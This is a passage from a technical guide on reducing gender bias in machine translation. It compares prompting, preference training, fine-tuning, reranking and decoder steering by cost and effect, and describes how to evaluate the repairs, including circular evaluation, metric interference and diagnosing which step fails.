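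Prompting is the easiest repair to try, but in the Hindi tests of Savi and colleagues the strongest prompt lowered Sarvam's accuracy. *FairTranslate* (2025) tested four language models on English into French. Prompts with more explanation of inclusive language improved inclusive translations but lowered BLEU for sentences about men and women, with a larger drop for men.

### Training on preferences

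Preference training uses pairs of answers to adjust a model's weights, making the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does this without a separate model to score the answers. *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data* (2025) applies DPO to general translation quality. The closest work on gender seems to be *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses DPO to train a model to rewrite biased sentences but does not involve translation.

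No published study appears to have measured how preference training affects gender accuracy in translation, although a gender reranker could supply the training pairs. When the reranker replaces "der Arzt" with "die Ärztin", the new translation can be marked as preferred over the old one. Gender-constrained search would keep the rest of the sentence the same, so the model would learn mainly about gender. However, the model could also learn the reranker's mistakes, such as linking "she" to the wrong person.

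### What the repairs cost to run

Training is a one-time cost, while reranking has a cost for every sentence. Let T be the cost of training, measured in ordinary translations that the same hardware could have produced. Let k be the number of candidates and s the share of sentences that need them. Reranking then adds s × (k − 1) translations per sentence, and its total cost overtakes that of training after

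N = T / (s × (k − 1)) sentences.

Scholz and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuning run took 16.9 hours on four GPUs, or about 68 GPU-hours. Saunders and Byrne's took minutes on one GPU, and the table uses ten minutes. The table also uses an invented translation speed of 10 sentences a second per GPU. For s, it uses either every sentence or 12% of them, because Saunders and Byrne found gendered words in 11% to 12% of the English sentences in their training data.

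| Training run | All sentences, 20 candidates | 12% of sentences, 20 candidates | 12% of sentences, 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes on one GPU | 316 sentences | 2,632 sentences | 12,500 sentences |
| 68 GPU-hours | about 130,000 | about 1.1 million | about 5.1 million |

A small fine-tuning run takes less computing power than reranking for almost any real use. A full fine-tuning run takes less only at a service with a lot of traffic. The calculation leaves out the time to find cues and check candidates, and it counts every candidate as a separate generation, although candidates in a beam search share some of the work. Rescoring requires both a tuned model and a second search for each sentence. Steering also slows every translation. Fucci and colleagues' unoptimised version produced 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second instead of 165.

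The labor of fine-tuning often costs more than the computing power. People have to write and check training sentences for each language, test the tuned model for forgetting, and repeat this work for each new base model. A reranker also needs its own tools for each language, but they keep working when the translation model changes. Reranking is also possible when only the company that owns the model can train it, which is reason enough for many users to choose it.

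### Does reranking only treat the symptom?

A reranker corrects individual translations without changing the model. The model's bias remains wherever the reranker doesn't run, including on sentences without a gender cue and in languages for which nobody has built the tools. The bias can also spread to systems trained on the model's output. Microsoft's text translation service produced the training translations for Bansal and colleagues' speech system, which learned to use masculine forms for about nine women in ten. Reranking by source cues would not have prevented this, because a sentence like "I am a teacher" has no gender cue. The text service would have needed information about the speaker.

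Training does not reliably remove the cause, which weakens the objection. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* tests a technique that removes gender associations from a model's internal representations of job words. It barely changed gender accuracy, which went from 67.95% to 68.13% in Spanish and from 48.57% to 48.42% in Russian. Other methods reduce the masculine default but leave the stereotypes. The models in *Does Context Help Mitigate Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation?* (2024) take neighbouring sentences as input along with the one they are translating. They produced many more correct feminine forms, but the gap in accuracy between stereotypical and other cases stayed the same or grew.

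Saunders and Byrne's fully tuned Hebrew model was still 21.0 points more accurate when the person's gender matched the job's stereotype, down from 26.4 points before fine-tuning. It had learned to write more feminine forms but not to ignore which jobs women usually have. Scholz and colleagues also found that later training on something else can undo what a model has learned about gender.

Fine-tuning and reranking can be used together. A tuned model ranks correct translations higher, so the reranker needs fewer candidates to find one. In German, tuning plus reranking with a beam of 4 reached 81.9%, almost the same as reranking the untuned model with a beam of 20 (81.8%). In Spanish, the combination was 5.4 points better. Hebrew was the only language where the wider beam helped more than tuning. A developer who controls the weights should probably fine-tune first, measure the remaining errors,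 and use reranking for explicit cues that the model still gets wrong. The objection that reranking doesn't fix the cause is true, but it doesn't help people who can't change the model.

### Choosing a repair

The right choice depends first on what the user has access to. The table lists the repair to try first in each situation, and the language column shows which languages researchers have tested it on.

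| Access | Budget | Repair | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One finished translation from a closed service | A second model, and an extra search or a few extra candidates per sentence | Rewrite the gendered words, or pool the output with candidates from another system and rerank | Rewriting for German, Spanish and Hebrew; pooled candidates for Hindi |
| Several candidates, but no control over the search | Up to about 20 candidates for each sentence with a cue | Reranking | Any language with a reliable gender check |
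| Control over the search, but no means of training | Two searches per sentence | Gender-constrained search and reranking | German above all; Spanish and Hebrew also need a wide beam |
| Word probabilities, with the person's gender known in advance | Two small language models and slower translation | Decoder steering | Spanish, French and Italian, for speakers' words about themselves |
| The weights of a translation model | Minutes of training and a few hundred checked sentences | Fine-tuning, rescoring and then reranking | German and Spanish; in Hebrew, reranking alone did as well |
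| The weights of a language model that needs fine-tuning anyway | Tens of GPU-hours | Gender examples in the training mix, worded exactly like the prompts in use | Spanish, German and Arabic |
| The training data and a full training run | High | Gender tags from the start | Italian, for speakers' words about themselves |

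## Checking that the repair works

A reranker can raise gender accuracy on WinoMT and still do damage that WinoMT doesn't measure, such as changing the gender of somebody else in the sentence. Four tests cover most of the risks. The automatic ones come first because they are cheap:

1. **Paired sentences.** Translate a "he" version and a "she" version of each explicit sentence, and check that the person's gender follows the pronoun.
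2. **Ambiguous sentences.** Translate sentences without a gender cue, and check that the repair leaves them alone.
3. **Ordinary text.** Translate general text, and look for lost quality in the sentences that the repair changed.
4. **Human judgement.** Ask people who don't know which version is which to judge gender and fluency separately.

Each test needs the unrepaired system's translations of the same sentences for comparison.

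### Paired sentences

Minimal pair accuracy is the natural score for this test. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025), which introduced it, finds that models follow the pronoun much more easily for jobs associated with women. In that paper's tests, such jobs made up 77.4% of the pairs that TowerBase got right and 50.4% of those that TowerInstruct got right. The score therefore needs a breakdown by the gender associated with the job, because a repair could raise the overall score by getting more pairs right for jobs like librarian while still translating every female mechanic as a man.

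WinoMT's checker doesn't cover Hindi, but the test set by Currey and colleagues does, with 300 pairs per language. Its checker compares each translation with two human translations, one for each gender. It marks the translation wrong if it contains any word found only in the wrong-gender version.

A translation that hides the person's gender passes this check because it contains no word found only in the incorrect version. "Usne project pura kiya" would count as correct for both "he" and "she". The check therefore can't detect erased gender cues, the main fault in Hindi, and a repair that restores them wouldn't raise the score. A developer working on Hindi should also count how many translations contain a word found only in the correct version.

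The two translations in a pair should differ only where gender requires it. Currey and colleagues found that three commercial systems scored on average 9.6 BLEU points higher on the masculine versions than on the feminine ones. Wrong genders probably account for some of that gap, but a German speaker who checked the most uneven pairs also found differences in unrelated parts of the sentence. One model translated "I wanted my father back" almost correctly, as "I wanted my father", but turned "I wanted my mother back" into "I took care of my mother". Reranking could widen the gap because it has to pick lower-ranked candidates more often for the feminine versions.

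WinoMT accuracy also ignores the second person mentioned in each sentence. Saunders and colleagues use ΔL2 to measure how much a repair changes the rate at which this person's gender matches the pronoun. It should be close to zero. ΔL2 was 27 to 30 points after fine-tuning on one-person sentences, but only 1.1 points in German and 0.3 in Spanish after fine-tuning on two-person sentences with gender tags, which still reached 77.4% and 80.6% accuracy. Their later reranking study doesn't report ΔL2, so anyone who uses that method should measure it.

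### Sentences without a gender cue

When the source sentence leaves gender ambiguous, the program should output the system's usual translation, so the number of changed translations on such sentences should be zero. Counting changes doesn't require a tool that detects gender, so that tool's mistakes can't affect the result.

Manna and colleagues' version of WinoMT, which replaces "he" and "she" with "they", suits this test. Any change to the translation means the program detected a cue that isn't in the source sentence. A system that uses sampling should save its usual translation for the comparison, because a new sample could differ for unrelated reasons.

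In the Hindi experiment, Savi and colleagues left 21,595 benchmark sentences outside the target subset, so accuracy on these should have stayed the same. Their totals imply that it stayed at about 89.4% for Sarvam but fell from 90.8% to 89.1% for GPT-4o-mini with PAR, a net loss of about 375 sentences. They don't discuss this drop. The cause could be false cues or generating those translations again.

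### Ordinary text, and why BLEU hardly moves

Few words in a general test set depend on anybody's gender. *The Gender-GAP Pipeline* (Muller, Alastruey and colleagues, 2023) counted gendered nouns such as "mother" and "man" in 1,997 English news sentences. Feminine nouns made up 0.166% of all words and masculine nouns 0.203%, or about one word in 270 together. The list has only about ten nouns per gender and leaves out pronouns and professions, so the true share is higher but still small.

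A BLEU score can stay nearly the same even if every change the repair makes is wrong. Suppose a test set has 3,000 sentences of 25 words each, and the repair changes an article and a noun in 90 of them. That is 180 words out of 75,000, or 0.24%. If all these changes were mistakes, a BLEU score of 42.7 would fall by only roughly 0.2 points, assuming the changed phrases had matched the reference about as often as the rest of the text.

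The fine-tuned models that changed the second person's gender lost only 0.3 BLEU points in German and 0.1 in Spanish. Saunders and colleagues say it is unsurprising that their reranker left BLEU steady, because general test sets aren't designed to show subtle gender effects.

Reporting how many sentences the repair changed, and scoring only those, is more informative than an overall score. In the example, a loss of 10 BLEU points on the 90 changed sentences would barely change the overall score. Many QE metrics favour masculine translations, so a small drop in score after a correct change to the feminine doesn't prove that quality fell. People should also read a sample of the changed sentences.

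### Human judgement

Annotators should rate gender and fluency separately, because a translation can do well on one and badly on the other. Savi and colleagues told their annotators to rate grammar and naturalness without considering whether the translation preserved the gender. But the same people answered both questions and saw the English, so they knew which gender to look for.

A stricter design would show one group only the Hindi and ask whether the person is a man or a woman, with "impossible to tell" as a third option. A program could then compare the answers with the gender cue in the English source to measure what an ordinary reader learns from the translation. A second group, who also wouldn't see the English, could rate fluency.

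Currey and colleagues checked their annotators by mixing correct human translations in with the machine output without telling them. In French, Hindi and Russian, the annotators often disagreed about these translations, which suggests that some of them were rejecting correct work. The researchers then relied on whichever annotator had accepted more of the human translations. They also tried having people judge the swapped pairs, but agreement in their first attempts was so low that they left this for future work. Annotators need training for the task, and *ConGA*'s written guidelines would be a reasonable starting point.

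The sample also has to be large enough. With 100 sentences, the 95% margin of error on a share near 50% is about ±10 points, and with 400 it is about ±5.

### When the same program chooses and evaluates

An evaluation is circular if it checks translations with the same program that chose them, or a closely related one. Suppose a grammar tool mislabels a masculine noun as feminine. The reranker then picks a candidate containing that noun when the source refers to a woman, and an evaluation that uses the same tool counts the error as a success.

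In the Hindi study, the rerankers and the automatic judge share some grammar rules. Savi and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their human study as the main evidence. The judge's 83.8% agreement with human labels has a margin of error of about 7 points, because it was measured on only 100 examples.

The human study had equal numbers of the three sentence types, so a fair comparison averages the judge's scores for the three types equally. Savi and colleagues don't state whether the human study used repaired translations from GPT-4o-mini or Sarvam, so the table shows the judge's results for both.

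| | Judge, GPT-4o-mini | Judge, Sarvam | People, system not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender preserved, no repair | 9.4% | 13.4% | 10.3% |
| Gain from SAR | 13.9 points | 11.9 points | 8.3 points |
| Gender preserved with PAR | 52.6% | 44.2% | 81.3% |
| Gain from PAR | 43.2 points | 30.8 points | 71.0 points |

The unrepaired scores don't show which system it was, because the confidence interval for the human figure (7.0% to 14.0%) includes both of the judge's figures. With either system, the judge gives SAR more credit than people did and PAR much less.

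Random mistakes can't easily explain the result for SAR. Let h be the chance that the judge recognises a preserved cue, and f the chance that it sees one where there is none. If the true share of preserved cues is p, the judge reports

hp + f(1 − p)

and so it reports a true gain of g as (h − f) × g. Since h − f can't be greater than 1, a judge with the same error rates before and after the repair can only understate a gain. PAR fits this pattern, with ratios of 0.61 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.43 for Sarvam. For SAR the ratios are 1.7 and 1.4. The judge therefore seems to make more mistakes in SAR's favour than in favour of the unrepaired translations, as one would expect from a circular evaluation. The evidence is limited, because the human figure for SAR has a margin of error of at least three or four points. That could explain the whole gap if the system was Sarvam.

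The judge errs in opposite directions for the two repairs, so no single correction would fix its scores, and each repair needs its own human check.

### Metric interference

General quality scores have the same problem. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call it metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They generated 20 Chinese translations of each English sentence and used a metric to pick the one most similar to the others. COMET and BLEURT are neural metrics that compare a translation with a reference.

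| How the translation was chosen | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable word at each step | 87.22 | 72.89 | 44.46 |
| With COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 40.21 |
| With BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 39.14 |

COMET scores improved only when COMET was used to choose the translations, and BLEURT scores improved only when BLEURT was used. A developer who used COMET both to choose translations and to evaluate them would report a clear success, even though BLEURT fell slightly and BLEU fell by more than four points.

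Evaluating with a different metric doesn't always help. In the other three translation directions, COMET and BLEURT rose together, but this is weak confirmation because neural metrics learn from similar data and make many of the same errors. The problem also affects language models that rate translations. When Prometheus 2 chose the translations, its average rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell. In a 2024 translation competition, automatic metrics ranked a system that used COMET to choose its output first in all 11 language pairs, but human judges did not.

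Pombal and colleagues also tried to correct the affected metric by predicting its score from several other metrics. Across all comparisons, the corrected score ranked systems no better than COMET (both 82.8% on their accuracy measure). Among the strongest systems, it did slightly better, with 68.5% against COMET's 67.8%.

Tan and colleagues followed better practice in their study of large candidate pools. They used only CometKiwi 22 to choose translations, evaluated them with other metrics, and had four bilingual annotators rate a sample. The equivalent for a gender reranker is to evaluate with a different word aligner and grammar tool from those used for reranking, then have people check some of the changed sentences.

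### Finding the step that fails

Once the evaluation is sound, the next task is to find out where the remaining errors come from. For the repair to succeed, the program has to find the right cue, the pool has to contain the right form, and the program has to choose a candidate that has it:

success = cue found × right form in the pool × right candidate chosen

Each rate should count only the sentences that passed the previous step. To measure them, somebody labels a sample of explicit sentences and inspects the cues and candidate pools as well as the final translations. In an invented sample of 200 sentences, the results might be:

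| Step | Sentences that pass | Rate | Sentences lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right cue found | 190 of 200 | 0.95 | 10 |
| Right form in the pool | 127 of 190 | 0.67 | 63 |
| Right candidate chosen | 121 of 127 | 0.95 | 6 |

The product is 0.95 × 0.67 × 0.95, or about 0.60. Perfect cue finding or perfect choosing alone would raise it to 0.64, but a perfect pool would raise it to 0.90, so the pool is the first thing to fix. If the right form appears in some pools but only once or twice, more samples should help. If it almost never appears, the system needs more varied candidates, from gender-constrained search or from prompting for both genders.

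The product leaves out sentences that come out right even though a step failed. If the program misses a cue, it keeps the usual translation, which may already have the right gender. If that were true for 5 of the 10 sentences with missed cues, accuracy would be 126 out of 200, or 63%. Most such sentences will be about men, because the usual translation tends to be masculine, so counting them separately for men and women is useful. If the pool includes the usual translation but lacks the right form, the sentence can't come out right this way, because the usual translation must be wrong too.

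The Spanish results of Saunders and colleagues show how much this can matter. Their best set-up reached 66.3% accuracy with oracle cues. In their earlier study, the coreference tool had matched human labels on 84% of WinoMT sentences, so multiplying the two figures (0.84 × 0.663) gives an expected accuracy of about 56% with inferred cues. The measured accuracy was 63.5%.

Part of the difference probably comes from wrong links that do no harm. In "The assistant hired the driver as he offered an excellent service," the usual German translation makes both people masculine, so linking "he" to the assistant changes nothing. Another reason, Saunders and colleagues suggest, is that sentences that confuse the coreference tool are also hard to translate, so many of them would have failed even with the right cue. Each rate therefore has to be measured on the sentences that passed the previous step,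 not on the whole test set.

### Common failures

The reranker can work correctly and still leave a translation unchanged. It kept the top candidate from ordinary beam search in four of the five examples that Saunders and colleagues print. Three of those sentences had "he" as the pronoun and were already translated correctly. The fourth was the broker sentence, where none of the candidates had a female broker.

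Overcorrection also needs to be diagnosed before anyone tries to fix it. In German, constrained search with oracle cues and a beam of 20 moved ΔG from 18.6 to −3.6. The gap is now much smaller, but the system does slightly worse on men than on women. Wrong cues can't be the cause, because they came from the correct labels. The error must come from the candidate pool, the choice of candidate or WinoMT's own check.

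| Symptom | Likely causes | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Too many feminine forms (negative ΔG) | False feminine cues, or a gender check that misses masculine forms or reads plural "die" as feminine | Repeat the test with oracle cues, then read the errors on men |
| The second person's gender changes | The pronoun is linked to the wrong person, or the score ignores people without a cue | Measure ΔL2, and prefer candidates that leave the other person as in the usual translation |
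| Broken agreement elsewhere, as in "eine ausgezeichnete Service" for the masculine "Service" | Gender-constrained search changes words that don't describe a person | Limit changes to words linked to the person, and check the grammar of the whole sentence |
| Redundant gender words, as in "mahila engineer bani" | The score rewards every gendered word, or the prompt always asks for one | Check the verb first, and add a word only if the grammar hides the gender |
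| No effect on sentences that were wrong | The program missed the cue, the pool lacks the right form, or quality outweighs gender in the score | Measure the three rates separately |
| Automatic scores rise but human scores don't | The same tools choose and evaluate | Evaluate with different tools and a blinded human sample |
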